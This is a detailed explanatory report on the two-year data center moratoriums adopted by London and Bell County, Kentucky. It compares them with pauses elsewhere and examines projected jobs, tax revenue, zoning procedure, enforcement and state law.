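Pikeville is the most useful Kentucky comparison on jobs because the city has published the developer's numbers. For a first phase of 25 to 30 megawatts, the developer projects more than 190 construction jobs and 40 permanent full-time jobs, with pay well above Pike County's median household income.

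Employment drops more steeply after construction at larger projects elsewhere. A data center planned in Hood County, Texas, would employ 2,000 construction workers at the peak and 220 permanent employees, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Permanent as a share of construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikeville, first phase | More than 190 | 40 | About 21% |
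| Hood County, Texas | 2,000 at the peak | 220 | 11% |

Scaling the Pikeville figures to 360 megawatts would give about 480 to 580 permanent jobs in Bell County. That is probably too high, since a large campus doesn't need a separate manager, security desk and repair team for every 30 megawatts. The Texas project and the Kentucky campus that Knuckles cites, with about 175 permanent jobs, suggest that around 200 is more likely. All of these numbers come from developers' plans, not from counts of people at work.

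Officials in Pikeville have taken the same view of their own project. "Projections are not the same as enforceable obligations," the city wrote, and it is commissioning an independent analysis of what similar projects have delivered. It also wants real penalties for missed job targets and terms that would bind any later owner of the property. Binding later owners matters in Bell County because the landowner is looking for a tenant and may not run the data center itself.

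Even 200 jobs would be welcome in a county that has been losing people and payroll for years, but the better economic argument is probably about taxes. When people leave a county, fewer are left to pay for its schools and roads. A data center can add a great deal of taxable property while bringing few new pupils and, once it is built, little traffic. Few other industries could add as much to a small mountain county's budget with so little extra demand on its services.

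Some people in the region have made this case. Supporters of a rival petition, *Bring AI Data Centers and High-Tech Jobs to Eastern Kentucky*, argue that the taxes could pay for schools and emergency services without a heavier burden on local families. They also hope technology jobs would give young people a reason to stay.

The size of the benefit is much harder to estimate. One company told Hood County officials that it could add $5 billion to $20 billion to the tax base, a range too wide to be much help in writing a budget. In Wolfe County, the data center next to Barbara Campbell's home paid a total of $11,450 in property and occupational taxes for 2024 and 2025. That isn't a fair forecast for a multibillion-dollar hyperscale campus, but it shows that a data center doesn't necessarily bring in much revenue. Raymond Banks, the Wolfe County judge-executive, defended the facility in 2023,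 saying that "anything we get here is better than nothing."

How much tax revenue a data center would bring Bell County depends on what the county taxes and whether it gives any of the money back. Officials in Pikeville expect a significant part of the $250 million investment there to be computing equipment, which would be subject to personal property tax. They have ruled out cutting local taxes to attract a tenant. But computers lose value quickly, so a tax base made of them will shrink unless the operator keeps buying new ones. Bell County would need a year-by-year revenue estimate to know how much it could safely promise its schools.

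### Traffic, home values and secrecy

The petition's author expected more traffic on Highway 92 and Bell Jellico Mine Road during construction and operation, and construction is the more serious concern. If a project had 2,000 workers at the peak of construction, as in the Texas plan, and each drove alone, they would make 4,000 trips a day, not counting trucks. A permanent staff of about 200, working in shifts, would make only a small fraction of those trips. A traffic study could show whether the roads need wider lanes or turning lanes, and the county could then ask the developer to pay for them before heavy work began.

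There is much less evidence about home values. Campbell believes the noise in Wolfe County must affect the value of nearby property, because it is the first thing a visitor notices. LEX 18 found that county assessments there haven't changed, but assessments are official estimates and can lag behind what a buyer would pay. In a rural area where few houses sell each year, any loss may take a long time to appear in the records. The fear is reasonable for the houses closest to a loud site, but nobody has shown how large the loss would be or how far it would extend.

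Secrecy makes all of these questions harder to answer. Developers have some legitimate reasons for it, as they may be negotiating for land or competing with other companies for the same power. But residents can't check a water estimate or job projection they haven't seen. WEKU's *Northeast Kentucky data center draws resident questions on transparency, jobs* (2026) describes a June 2026 town hall where people pressed the judge-executives of Greenup and Boyd counties about transparency and jobs at a data center that TeraWulf plans to own. In Hood County, Commissioner Dave Eagle complained of "too many unanswered questions" and of pressure to approve plans without full information.

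Pikeville's approach suggests that a local government can disclose a good deal before a tenant signs. The city has named the developer, published their preliminary agreement and given figures for power, investment and jobs. It has also promised to release the complete terms of any final agreement before the city commission votes. Pikeville's developer has no final agreement with an end user either, so the lack of one in Bell County doesn't explain why the public there has so little information.

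### Yellow Creek and the tannery

Promises about a clean new employer remind some people in Bell County of Yellow Creek. Knuckles, who grew up with the story, uses it to explain why residents reacted so strongly to the data center.

A tannery opened beside the creek in Middlesboro, the county's largest city, in 1890. It became an important employer, with 363 production and administrative workers counted in a 1981 federal workplace survey. The tannery used chromium to turn hides into leather and sent its wastewater into the city's sewage system. The treatment plant couldn't handle the industrial waste, which flowed on into Yellow Creek. The water changed color and stank, and fish died. Studies found chromium, zinc and fecal matter in the creek, and far less aquatic life than before.

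In 1980 residents formed Yellow Creek Concerned Citizens. They circulated petitions and went to meeting after meeting, while people elsewhere dismissed them as troublemakers and disgruntled former workers. Environmental law worked too slowly, so they eventually sued under the older legal claims of trespass and nuisance. The creek has since improved, although some of the people who fought for it died before seeing the result. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency includes the tannery in its database of hazardous sites but has not put it on the National Priorities List, its list of the most serious ones.

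Knuckles tells this history in an opinion column. The employment figure and the federal listing come from official records. The description of how opponents were treated is closer to local memory, but that memory is relevant because it influenced how people heard Murray's promises.

The tannery comparison is weak as a prediction about pollution. Knuckles concedes that a data center "is not a tannery, and it should not be treated as one." A tannery soaks hides in chemicals and has to dispose of what is left, while a data center's main waste is heat. A data center can still pollute through diesel exhaust, fuel spills or treated cooling water, but it has no process that produces chromium waste on anything like the same scale. Its noise would also stop when it closed, whereas metals can remain in a creek bed for decades.

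The comparison favors the tannery on jobs. The tannery employed 363 people, while a hyperscale campus might have about 200 permanent workers. Many families put up with the tannery because it paid their wages. Fewer households would have that reason to put up with a data center, although many more could benefit from the taxes it pays.

The history is more persuasive as a warning about public systems. Middlesboro's treatment plant served the whole city, and one industrial user sent it more than it could handle. Residents raise the same kind of problem when they ask whether a data center would strain the water supply or shift costs onto other electricity customers. A county can reduce the risk by checking each system's capacity beforehand and making the developer pay for any expansion.

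Yellow Creek also shows the value of objecting early. The group there formed 90 years after the tannery opened, when the water was already polluted and hundreds of jobs depended on the company responsible. Bell County residents objected before the data center had a tenant. At that stage, the developer could still change the cooling system or move the generators away from houses, and the county could still require written limits on noise and water use.

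## What London and Bell County each voted for

London and Bell County both banned new data centers for about two years rather than starting with limits on noise or water use. London's ban is much better documented because the city posts a list of its ordinances with their dates.

### London's Ordinance 2026-16

London's council held the first reading of Ordinance 2026-16 on July 6, 2026, and passed it at the second reading on August 3, according to the City of London, Kentucky's *Official Acts & Records Directory*. The city published the ordinance on August 5 and summarizes it as a "moratorium and prohibition on data centers" from the date of enactment through September 30, 2028.

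The directory still lists the ordinance as a "draft," probably only because nobody has updated the entry. Two other ordinances that went through both readings and publication in the same weeks have the same label.

The council added the ban to the city's development ordinance, which contains its zoning rules. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Cities Vary Responses to Data Center Interest* (2026) explains that most cities wrote their zoning rules before anyone expected a data center. Officials may therefore have no obvious category for one when it is proposed. In Simpson County, a proposed data center with its own power plant was allowed under the rules for a "service establishment." Ashley Wilmes of the Kentucky Resources Council told Ramlagan that this category was meant for businesses like laundromats and hair salons. London's amendment prevents data centers from being allowed in this way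 while the ban lasts.

Bowling Green adopted permanent rules on June 16 without first passing a moratorium, according to the Kentucky League of Cities. The city allows data centers in heavy industrial zones, and in light industrial zones with a conditional use permit, which requires case-by-case review. Data center buildings and power lines must be at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools, churches, hospitals and nursing homes. Operators may test generators only on weekday afternoons. Applicants also need written confirmation from each utility that serving the data center won't harm other customers.

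According to the city's summary, London's ordinance sets no such conditions, but the ban gives the city time to write them. If the council hasn't adopted any when the ban ends, a developer could apply under the older zoning rules.

### What the London ban covers

The ban applies within London's city limits, WKYT reported. The city's ordinance doesn't bind land elsewhere in Laurel County, which has its own fiscal court. This limits the ban's effect because large data centers need a lot of land. One developer wanted 380 acres for a project in Cave City, in south-central Kentucky, and a tract that size is usually easier to find outside a city. If London annexed such a tract, the ban would presumably apply there too.

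Neither the city's summary nor the news reports of the vote define a data center or mention any exemptions. Hospitals, banks and telephone companies often have server rooms, and a broad enough definition could stop them from building more.

Other Kentucky governments have chosen to cover different types of facilities. LEX 18's *Rowan County approves two year data center moratorium ahead of potential projects* describes a ban on large-scale data centers only. The Owensboro Times reported that Daviess County's proposed ordinance concerned the construction and expansion of large-scale data centers and other information technology facilities. La Grange's 2025 moratorium was the broadest. The City of La Grange, Kentucky's *2026 Resolutions/Ordinances (not published to AM Legal)* lists it as a 150-day moratorium on applications for "Data Centers of any size" and for data storage facilities.

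London's one-sentence summary includes no minimum size, which suggests a broad ban, but a summary that short could easily leave out a threshold. LEX 18 described the ordinance as a ban on new data centers, so an existing one could presumably keep operating. It is unclear whether its owner could expand it.

### The vote and the dissent

The council passed the ordinance 5-1, with Councilman Bruner opposed. The City of London, Kentucky's *Minutes of a Special Meeting of City Council* (2026), from March 9, list him as John Bruner and name five other members: Justin Young, Jim Baker, Donna House, Kelly Greene and Judd Weaver. Those five probably cast the votes in favor, but a council seat could have changed hands before the August vote, since the city changed mayors between mid-May and late July.

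Neither station's report of the vote gives Bruner's reasons. He may have wanted to attract data centers, or preferred a shorter pause or permanent rules like Bowling Green's. He seems to have supported another measure that evening, a new agreement on emergency medical services, which the council approved unanimously.

City leaders said the moratorium would give them time to study what data centers have done to communities in Kentucky and elsewhere, including possible effects on infrastructure and local resources, according to LEX 18. The reports don't mention who will do the study, what it will cost or when it is due.

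### Who can extend the ban, and for how long

London's planning commission may vote to extend the moratorium for up to one additional year, according to the city's own summary. LEX 18 also reported this, but WKYT reported that the council has that power.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to influence the decision, because voters elect the council but planning commissioners are appointed. The council could presumably also lengthen the ban by amending the ordinance, but that would require two readings. The city's summary doesn't mention a similar requirement for the commission, or whether it would have to hold a hearing or give a reason.

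News reports call this a two-year moratorium, but it is somewhat longer:

| Period | Length | Days |
|---|---|---|
| August 3, 2026, to September 30, 2028 | 25 months and 27 days | 789 |
| The same, with a full one-year extension | 37 months and 27 days | 1,154 |

The ban therefore lasts just under 26 months, or just under 38 if the commission uses the full extension. Each period is two days shorter if counted from publication on August 5.

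### Whether a developer had approached London

No developer has publicly proposed a data center in London. The city's summary of the ordinance doesn't mention one, and neither do the reports of the August vote or the Kentucky Lantern's October list of projects.

In Rowan County, Judge-Executive Harry Clark said no one had approached the county about a data center, LEX 18 reported. London officials have made no comparable statement on record, so it is possible that someone had approached the city. Any project the state energy commission has in mind for Laurel County could be outside the city, where London's ban wouldn't apply, or could be only an early inquiry.

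Nondisclosure agreements sometimes prevent local officials from talking about a developer. In Cave City, the company Kentucky Industrial Alliance discussed its 380-acre project with city leaders under a complete nondisclosure agreement, according to the Kentucky League of Cities. If London officials were under a similar agreement, the public record would look much the same as it does now.

The timing of London's vote is weak evidence against a hidden project. Cave City held the second reading of its moratorium on May 20, two days after residents objected to the data center at a special meeting. London waited four weeks between readings, although its council often moves faster. It passed a new budget in June with readings on consecutive days, and did the same in July with an easement for Kentucky Utilities at Levi Jackson Park. (Nothing in the city's record connects the easement to a data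 center.) The council could also have held the second reading at any of the five completed special meetings that the city lists between July 6 and August 3.

London most likely acted as a precaution, as Rowan County did. No one in the reporting has connected London's vote to Bell County's conflict with Murray Industries, and the concerns of people living beside the Bell County site are not evidence of what worried London's council.

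### Bell County's measure

On July 2, the Bell County Fiscal Court unanimously approved a two-year moratorium on data center construction, Knuckles wrote. News reports don't give the measure's number or quote its text.

They also don't identify July 2 as the final reading, though it probably was, since fiscal courts usually vote only at the second reading. Knuckles described the moratorium as approved, and a few days later the county attorney, Chris Douglas, spoke of it as a rule people could already violate. If July 2 had been only the first reading, the court would have had to vote again later that month, and there is no report of a second vote. The date of the first reading is unknown, but it may have been in June, when the dispute over the project was at its height.

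Douglas told Niemeyer on August 3 that it would violate the measure to have "boots on the ground," meaning workers improving the site for the purpose of building a data center. By that interpretation, the ban covers site preparation as well as construction, but only if the work is for a data center. A landowner could clear brush for a pasture, but not to prepare for a data center. Emily Diaz, the opponent whose family lives next to the site, argued that all of Murray's work there so far had been for the data center.

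The measure, as reported, bans construction, so Murray could still look for a tenant, negotiate a contract for electricity and pay engineers to design the buildings. He could then be ready to start building soon after the ban ended. A substation on the property is harder to classify, because it isn't a data center but might have no other customer. Douglas's interpretation seems to cover work on a substation if its purpose was to get a data center built.

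Other counties chose wording that covers more stages of a project. The Allen County Fiscal Court's Ordinance 26-03 prohibits the construction, development and operation of data centers and data storage facilities for two years, according to WNKY's *Allen County pauses data center development for two years*. The Daviess County proposal would have stopped officials from accepting or reviewing applications. Only "construction" appears in the coverage of Bell County's ordinance, but the ordinance itself may contain similar language, since reporters often shorten a legal text to its main point.

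It isn't clear whether the ban covers the whole county or only the land outside its cities, such as Pineville and Middlesboro. This may not matter much for the Murray project, which is on former mining land near the Knox County line. The county line matters more, because Bell County's moratorium wouldn't apply to any part of Murray's property that is in Knox County.

No report gives an official end date. Two years from the vote would be July 2, 2028, but the period might run from publication instead, so early July 2028 is a reasonable estimate. On that estimate, London's ban began about a month after Bell County's and will end about three months later. It is also unknown whether the Bell County court kept the option of an extension.

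The county's official purpose is less clear than London's. Niemeyer reported that the court acted after hearing a backlash from residents, but that doesn't explain what the magistrates plan to do with the two years. Judge-Executive Albey Brock was on vacation when Niemeyer tried to reach him in early August. Knuckles, a columnist, sees the pause as a chance to demand answers and "not necessarily a no," but the court may or may not share that view.

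### Why Bell County's vote can look like an August decision

On August 12, Ramlagan published a story about Bell County headlined "Rural Kentucky county passes two-year data center moratorium." The story didn't include the date of the vote, so a reader who saw only that story would naturally assume that the fiscal court had just acted.

Earlier coverage places the Bell County Fiscal Court's vote in July, not August. Knuckles gave the date as July 2 in a column published on July 31, and Niemeyer wrote on August 4 that the fiscal court had passed the ban "last month." The column is the only source for the exact day and the unanimous vote, but Niemeyer's news story independently supports the month.

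London's council voted on the evening of August 3, and Niemeyer's story about Bell County came out early the next morning, which made the two moratoriums easier to confuse. By mid-August, a search for news of a two-year moratorium in southeastern Kentucky would have turned up both places, but only London's vote was clearly dated to August.

The main terms of the two measures are as follows:

| | London | Bell County |
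|---|---|---|
| Ordinance number | 2026-16 | Unknown |
| First reading | July 6, 2026 | Unknown |
| Date of vote | August 3, 2026 | July 2, 2026 |
| Vote | 5-1 | Unanimous |
| Area covered | Land within the city limits | Bell County; unknown whether this includes its cities |
| End date | September 30, 2028 | Exact date unknown; about July 2, 2028 |
| Extension | Up to one year, by vote of the planning commission | Unknown |
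| Definition and exemptions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Known local project | None | Murray Industries' proposed 360-megawatt data center |

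## Why the pauses last two years

London city leaders said they needed time to study what data centers had done to other communities, LEX 18 reported. They did not explain why the pause should last two years, and the same goal could also justify six months. No Bell County official is on record with a reason for the length either, so any explanation of the two-year figure is an inference.

The simplest explanation is that officials picked a round number that another county had already used. Allen County, on the Tennessee border, had passed a 24-month moratorium by early June 2026, weeks before Bell County voted. Nobody has said that Bell County or London copied it, but Kentucky's moratoriums tend to run for standard lengths. In WinCity Voices' *Winchester pauses data centers amid zoning concerns*, Rob Jeffries, the planning director of Winchester, a city east of Lexington, said the pauses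 in surrounding communities ranged from six months to two years.

### How long other governments chose

One year seems to be the most common length in Kentucky. The table below lists four one-year pauses, and WDRB, WNKY and PBS reported others in Bullitt, Edmonson and Boyle counties.

| Government | Date of vote | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldham County | Mid-2025 | 150 days | None reported |
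| Lexington | June 9, 2026; extended October 8 | To October 31, 2026, then to October 31, 2027 | Zoning rules didn't define or regulate data centers |
| Cave City | May 20, 2026 | One year | Time for a committee to work on permanent rules |
| Daviess County | May 28, 2026 | One year | Time to research residents' concerns |
| Mercer County | August 11, 2026 | One year | None reported; critics wanted new zoning rules first |
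| Winchester | September 1, 2026 | One year | No zone for data centers |
| Allen County | By June 8, 2026 | Two years | Time to study infrastructure and review local rules |
| Bell County | July 2, 2026 | Two years | None reported; residents had objected to a project |
| London | August 3, 2026 | To September 30, 2028 | Time to study effects on other communities |
| Rowan County | By September 1, 2026 | Two years | No zoning; time to consider a permit process |
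| Woodford County | September 8, 2026 | Permanent | Farmland and residents' opposition |

Oldham County already had a data center application when it chose a 150-day pause. Western Hospitality Partners had dropped its plan for 600 megawatts and applied to build 100 instead. The fiscal court removed language that would have exempted this application, then passed the pause 4-2, according to Forward Kentucky's *Oldham County passes sweeping data center moratorium*.

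Allen County gave the most detailed account of how it would use the two years. WNKY reported that officials there expect to work with consultants on environmental effects, utility capacity, possible economic benefits and the practices of similar communities. Judge-Executive Dennis Harper told Niemeyer that the county acted after seeing the "headaches" a hyperscale proposal had caused in neighboring Simpson County.

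Rowan County has no zoning, so a company could buy land and begin building a data center without the county knowing, Judge-Executive Harry Clark told LEX 18. Officials plan to consider a conditional use permit process. Clark said the county isn't trying to keep data centers out for good.

The fiscal court of Woodford County, west of Lexington, voted unanimously on September 8 to permanently ban data centers, landfills and large battery storage systems, as Niemeyer reported in *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center* (2026). Judge-Executive James Kay said residents universally opposed data centers and that developers would look for loopholes in regulations. He also wanted to avoid a divisive fight like the one over a proposed hyperscale project in Mercer County. No developer had pitched a project in Woodford County. Kay left open the possibility of changing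 the rules if data centers become cleaner and less intrusive, and a fiscal court could still lift the "permanent" ban.

Allen County, Rowan County and London chose two years when no particular project was publicly known in any of them. A long pause is easier to adopt, and less likely to lead to a lawsuit, when no landowner or developer is waiting for an answer. Bell County, however, adopted its two-year ban while a large project was already being prepared.

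### What has to happen during a pause

A pause only postpones applications. To have rules in place when it ends, a local government has to write and pass them, and each step takes time.

The City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026) lists the steps for passing an ordinance there. The council votes to begin the process, and planning staff notify the community and make a recommendation to a zoning committee. The committee advises the planning commission, which has 60 days from the council's vote to send the council a recommendation. The council can then hold a public hearing, and it gives the ordinance two readings before the final vote.

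Mercer County shows how long this can take in practice. Mercer County's *Planning & Zoning* page gives dates for its proposed data center zone:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since first hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning commission hears first draft | April 28 | 0 |
| Planning commission hears second draft | July 23 | 86 |
| Planning commission recommends final draft | July 30 | 93 |
| Fiscal court adopts one-year moratorium | August 11 | 105 |
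| Fiscal court holds first reading of the zoning rules | September 8 | 133 |
| Scheduled second reading | September 28 | 153 |

A 150-day pause that began with the first hearing would have run out three days before the scheduled second reading. The table also leaves out the time planners spent writing the first draft. The city of Harrodsburg, which shares a planning commission with the county, did not plan to hold its first reading until September 28.

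Drafting data center rules can take longer than six months. Planners in Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, worked on theirs for eight months, according to the WKU Herald. Bowling Green's commissioners considered those rules on the same day as a proposed six-month moratorium, which they voted down. A six-month pause passed when the drafting began would have expired about two months before the rules were ready. However, the planners finished without a pause because they had started early.

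The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends a pause of at least 180 days in *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, so that residents have a real chance to take part. Judging by Mercer and Warren counties, that is close to the minimum for a government with planners on staff, and a year would be more comfortable. A county without zoning needs longer because it has to set up a planning commission and adopt a land-use plan before it can zone. London already has zoning rules and a planning commission, so drafting alone doesn't explain its pause of almost 26 months.

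### How Lexington's short pause ran out

Lexington tried to amend its zoning in less than five months. DartPoints, a Dallas data center company, had bought a former Lexmark data center in the city for $29 million and planned to expand it. The council responded on June 9 with a 144-day moratorium, lasting until October 31. WEKU reported that members suspended their own rules to pass it on the day it reached the docket and told the planning commission to start work on a zoning amendment.

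The council paused data center development because the zoning ordinance had no definition of a data center and no rules for one, according to the motion quoted in lexingtonky.news' *Council temporarily halts data center development in Fayette County*. The planning commission was already considering a limit of 50,000 square feet for data centers in industrial zones as part of a plan for one area of the city.

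The commission held its hearing on July 30, nine days before its deadline. Residents spoke for hours, and many asked the city to slow down. Several commissioners agreed they had too little time, as Czar reported in *Planning Commission recommends tighter restrictions on future data centers in Lexington* (2026). The council had also given them a solar ordinance to review in the same 60 days. "Don't blame us, blame the council," said commissioner Frank Penn, as quoted in Snyder's *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers* (2026).

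They made several changes that day:

| Rule | Draft before the hearing | Commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | 50,000 square feet | 40,000 square feet |
| Maximum power | None | 25 megawatts |
| Distance from homes, schools and health care | 1,000 feet | 1,500 feet |
| Noise | A plan from the developer | 30 decibels over 24 hours |
| Cooling | A water conservation plan | No evaporative cooling |

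The noise limit suggests how rules written in a rush can go wrong. Thirty decibels is about as loud as a whisper, and a city neighborhood at night is often louder than that even without a data center. Depending on where the city measured the noise, a silent building might fail. The power cap was also half the 50 megawatts that DartPoints had planned to reach in the long run, according to Snyder's *Lexington council to hold another public hearing on data centers amid moratorium* (2026).

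The council was in recess when the recommendation arrived. It returned in August, scheduled a committee presentation for September 8 and held its own public hearing on October 6, when dozens of people spoke. On October 8, about three weeks before the ban was due to expire, the council again suspended its rules and voted 11-0 to extend it by a year, to October 31, 2027.

Two weeks later the council approved two more measures, which Czar described in *Lexington council advances new data center zoning rules, extends moratorium to 2027* (2026). One removed data centers as a primary use in six zones, and the other asked the planning commission to create a separate zone for them. In effect the council had restarted the main part of the work, this time with a year to finish it. Even if that work runs late, removing data centers from the six zones offers some protection, because Lexington prohibits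 any use that a zone doesn't list as permitted or conditional.

Other local governments have also extended short pauses or replaced them with longer ones. Georgetown, north of Lexington, extended its pause through June 30, 2027, to consider restrictions and a possible ban on hyperscale data centers, as Czar reported in *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers* (2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, began with a 150-day pause and in October approved an extension that could last until October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Prince George's County, Maryland, passed a six-month pause in September 2025 and a two-year one in July 2026. Its council still had to draft comprehensive legislation at the time of the second vote, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

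These cases are good evidence that five or six months is often too short, but weaker evidence for a two-year pause. Lexington, Georgetown and Charlotte all extended their pauses by about a year or less. Most of these extensions came too late to influence London and Bell County, which had already voted.

### The rules a pause could produce

Local governments could use a pause to adapt the Kentucky Resources Council's model ordinance. Its two main parts are a new zoning class for data centers and a conditional use permit that allows as much public input as possible on each project. The ordinance also covers noise, contaminated cooling water, and energy and water use, including their effect on other customers' bills, according to Ramlagan.

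Under this kind of permit, a local board reviews each project and can attach conditions to its approval. The board could, for example, require quieter fans at a site in a narrow valley and less water use at a site on a small stream, which a fixed countywide rule can't easily do. But the board needs someone who can check a developer's noise study or water estimate, and small governments may have to hire that help.

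The Louisville proposal that Ashley Wilmes, the group's director, criticized for relying on floor area called for a ban on data centers of more than 500,000 square feet, with conditional use permits for smaller ones. The two caps that Lexington's planners recommended make it possible to see the problem with such a rule:

25 megawatts ÷ 40,000 square feet = 625 watts per square foot

At that density, a building just under Louisville's limit could avoid the ban and still draw more than 300 megawatts, nearly as much as the project proposed in Bell County.

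A limit on floor area is practical because an inspector can check it from a building plan, and the area doesn't change when an operator installs more powerful computers. Floor area also affects stormwater and how a building looks from the road. Power seems a better guide to noise and heat, so Lexington's planners had good reason to recommend limits on both floor area and power.

London could add a class like this to its development ordinance. A county without zoning would need more preparation first and might prefer a separate permit law, similar to the one Rowan County is considering.

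### What two years might outlast

The state legislature, local elections and the developer's schedule could also explain the choice of two years, but no official in London or Bell County has cited any of them.

The dates for the legislature are fairly predictable. Kentucky's constitution requires regular sessions to end by March 30 in odd-numbered years and April 15 in even-numbered years. Most new laws take effect 90 days after the session ends, unless lawmakers declare an emergency or set another date. If both sessions use all their time, the calendar looks like this:

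| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Local elections | November 3, 2026 |
| 2027 legislative session | January 5 to March 30, 2027 |
| Most 2027 laws take effect | About June 29, 2027 |
| 2028 legislative session | January 4 to April 15, 2028 |
| Bell County's ban ends | About July 2, 2028 |
| Most 2028 laws take effect | About July 15, 2028 |
| London's ban ends | September 30, 2028 |

Both bans will outlast the 2027 legislative session, which is an advantage because that session could end without a data center law, as the 2026 session did. Lawmakers are at least preparing for the 2027 session. Republican senators said in June that they would research what rules the state needed, and residents spoke to lawmakers in Frankfort about data centers on October 1, as James reported in *Clock is ticking on Lexington's data center debate* (2026).

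Bell County's ban, however, might end about two weeks before an ordinary law passed in 2028 takes effect. London would have about 11 weeks after that law took effect to adjust its rules. The one-year pauses vary in the same way. Those in Cave City and Daviess County end in May 2027, a month before most new laws from that year's session take effect, while those in Mercer County and Winchester last into August and September.

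The elections are a poor reason for a two-year pause, because a six-month pause passed in July or August 2026 would also have outlasted them. Lexington's original pause would have ended three days too early to do so. Fiscal courts and city councils begin new terms in January 2027, so a two-year pause gives new members about 18 months or more to write rules, though they can also repeal it. London's ban ends about five weeks before the next city council election, in November 2028, so officials who want to extend it may have to decide during a campaign.

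The effect on a developer is the hardest to judge. A large data center can take as little as a year to design and build, so a tenant that needs computers soon could have one built elsewhere before Bell County's ban ended. The Pineville project's developer was still in talks with a potential user in July and might find it hard to keep them going for two years.

But Murray Industries could apparently still sign a tenant during the ban. Some tenants might be willing to wait, because new power plants take longer to build than the ban lasts. Nothing is public about the company's debts or financing, which would affect how long it could wait. London has no known data center developer that a moratorium could outlast.

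### The case against a long pause

The industry's main objection is that moratoriums hurt an area's reputation. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Niemeyer that they signal an area is "closed for business," even to other kinds of companies. He didn't cite an employer that had stayed away for this reason. A factory owner has little reason to care about a ban on data centers, but might worry about a local government that changes its rules suddenly. Clear permanent rules would ease that worry more than a long wait for them would.

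Lost revenue is a stronger objection when a developer has proposed a specific project. In Mercer County, school officials in Burgin hoped that a proposed hyperscale data center would bring their schools $25 million to $30 million a year, according to messages that an opponent of the project obtained and shared with WKMS. If the project were certain, a two-year delay would postpone $50 million to $60 million in school revenue. If the developer left, the schools would get none of the money. These figures are the hopes of people who favored the project, and no such estimate exists for Bell County. In London, the pause has not visibly cost the city any revenue so far, although the city can't easily count the developers it may have deterred.

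Local governments can also avoid most of a moratorium's drawbacks by waiting until a project appears to adopt one. Andrew Owen, who chairs Louisville's planning and zoning committee, called a moratorium an "absolute last resort" in June and argued that the committee could hold it in reserve. Lexington showed that a city can act quickly, since its council moved about a week after news of the DartPoints purchase. But waiting works only if officials hear about a project in time, and in a county like Rowan they might not.

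Supporters of long pauses answer that a year is too short to learn much. Bryan Smeathers, who attended the Daviess County vote, said a year wouldn't be enough to determine the effects on health and the environment. Winchester resident Misty Gay asked for two years instead of one because she was concerned about the water supply. They have a point, because several large data centers may open elsewhere in the meantime and give officials noise and water readings. Jeffries also worried that Winchester would attract developers if it were the only place nearby without a pause. By the same reasoning, developers may turn first to the places whose pauses end soonest.

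The most serious risk is that nobody uses the time. Jesse Wilmoth, who builds data centers, told Winchester's commissioners that a moratorium amounted to "kicking the can." A two-year pause continues even if officials do nothing, whereas a council that wants to extend a short pause has to vote again in public and explain what it has done since the last vote. A two-year pause with set dates for a study, a first draft and a hearing could offer the benefits of both.

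Some governments with shorter pauses have begun this way. Cave City's council planned a committee to work with the joint city-county planning commission, as Wilson reported in *Cave City approves second reading for data center moratorium* (2026). City attorneys in Ludlow, in northern Kentucky, were preparing to draft zoning amendments during the pause and aimed to finish before it ended, according to LINK nky (2026).

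Coverage of the London and Bell County moratoriums includes no mention of a committee, consultant, draft or deadline for new rules, and it isn't clear whether any work has started since the votes. If London's planners took eight months to draft rules, as Warren County's did, and the council took another two for hearings and readings, the planners would have to begin by about the end of November 2027 to finish before the moratorium ends. On the same schedule, Bell County would have to begin by about the start of September 2027, or earlier if it has to create zoning first.

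## Whether the pauses can be enforced

Bell County's moratorium had its first test within a month of the vote. On July 31, Tom Wright, who owns a construction company in Pikeville, went to look over the former mining land before moving in equipment, and a resident told him about the ban. Wright told Niemeyer that Dale Murray had asked him to clear brush and do "some site work." He said he didn't want to haul machines to the site only to be told to leave.

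### Proving what cleared land is for

Wright's account doesn't prove a violation. He had not started work when he spoke to Niemeyer, and there is no report that he started later. County Attorney Chris Douglas said site improvements would break the ban if their purpose was to build a data center. Wright knew about the data center project but couldn't recall whether Murray had specifically told him what was planned for the site.

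Clearing land doesn't show whether the owner plans to build a data center or a warehouse or use it as pasture, and those plans can change. In 2025 the Barren County Fiscal Court let a company move graves from land in Cave City. Judge-Executive Jamie Bewley Byrd later said people were talking at the time about businesses such as a distribution center or an ammunition company, according to Dix (2026), in *Barren County leaders discuss data center regulations during Fiscal Court meeting*. A developer now wants to build a hyperscale data center there. Murray could similarly say that he was preparing his land for any industrial tenant.

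Murray might have trouble persuading a judge that he cleared the land for something other than the data center. He had argued for the project in public only weeks earlier, and his neighbor Emily Diaz said he would be "extremely hard pressed" to give another reason for the clearing. In a lawsuit, the county could ask for his contracts, engineering drawings and correspondence with the utility. The utility's July filing described a substation on the property as under construction. That would be better evidence than cleared brush, because few other tenants would need 360 megawatts.

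The penalty for a violation is unknown. A small fine would mean little to a company that talks of investing billions, while a court order to stop work could hold up the whole project. Douglas had been in touch with Diaz and the sheriff's office by August 3, but there is no public account of what deputies would do if they found a crew working.

There have been no reports since then of a citation, stop-work order or lawsuit over the site. On October 22, the Kentucky Lantern reported that residents still worried Murray was trying to move forward. The ban may be having some effect even without a known penalty, because contractors have reason to avoid a job that the county attorney might call illegal.

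### What the statutes allow

If a developer sued, London and Bell County would each have to show that state law allowed it to stop construction. Kentucky's home rule statute for cities, KRS 82.082, lets a city do anything that serves a public purpose and doesn't conflict with the state constitution or a statute. The home rule statute for counties, KRS 67.083, gives fiscal courts a list of functions, including planning and zoning under the rules of KRS Chapter 100. Neither statute sets a maximum length for a moratorium.

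One section of Chapter 100, KRS 100.201 (reproduced by FindLaw), lets cities and counties adopt "interim zoning or other kinds of growth management regulations" for up to 12 consecutive months. The interim rules end sooner if permanent rules replace them. Before adopting them, a city or county must have a statement of goals and at least the land use part of a comprehensive plan, the long-term plan on which zoning rests. The planning commission is supposed to finish the rest of the plan while the interim rules are in effect.

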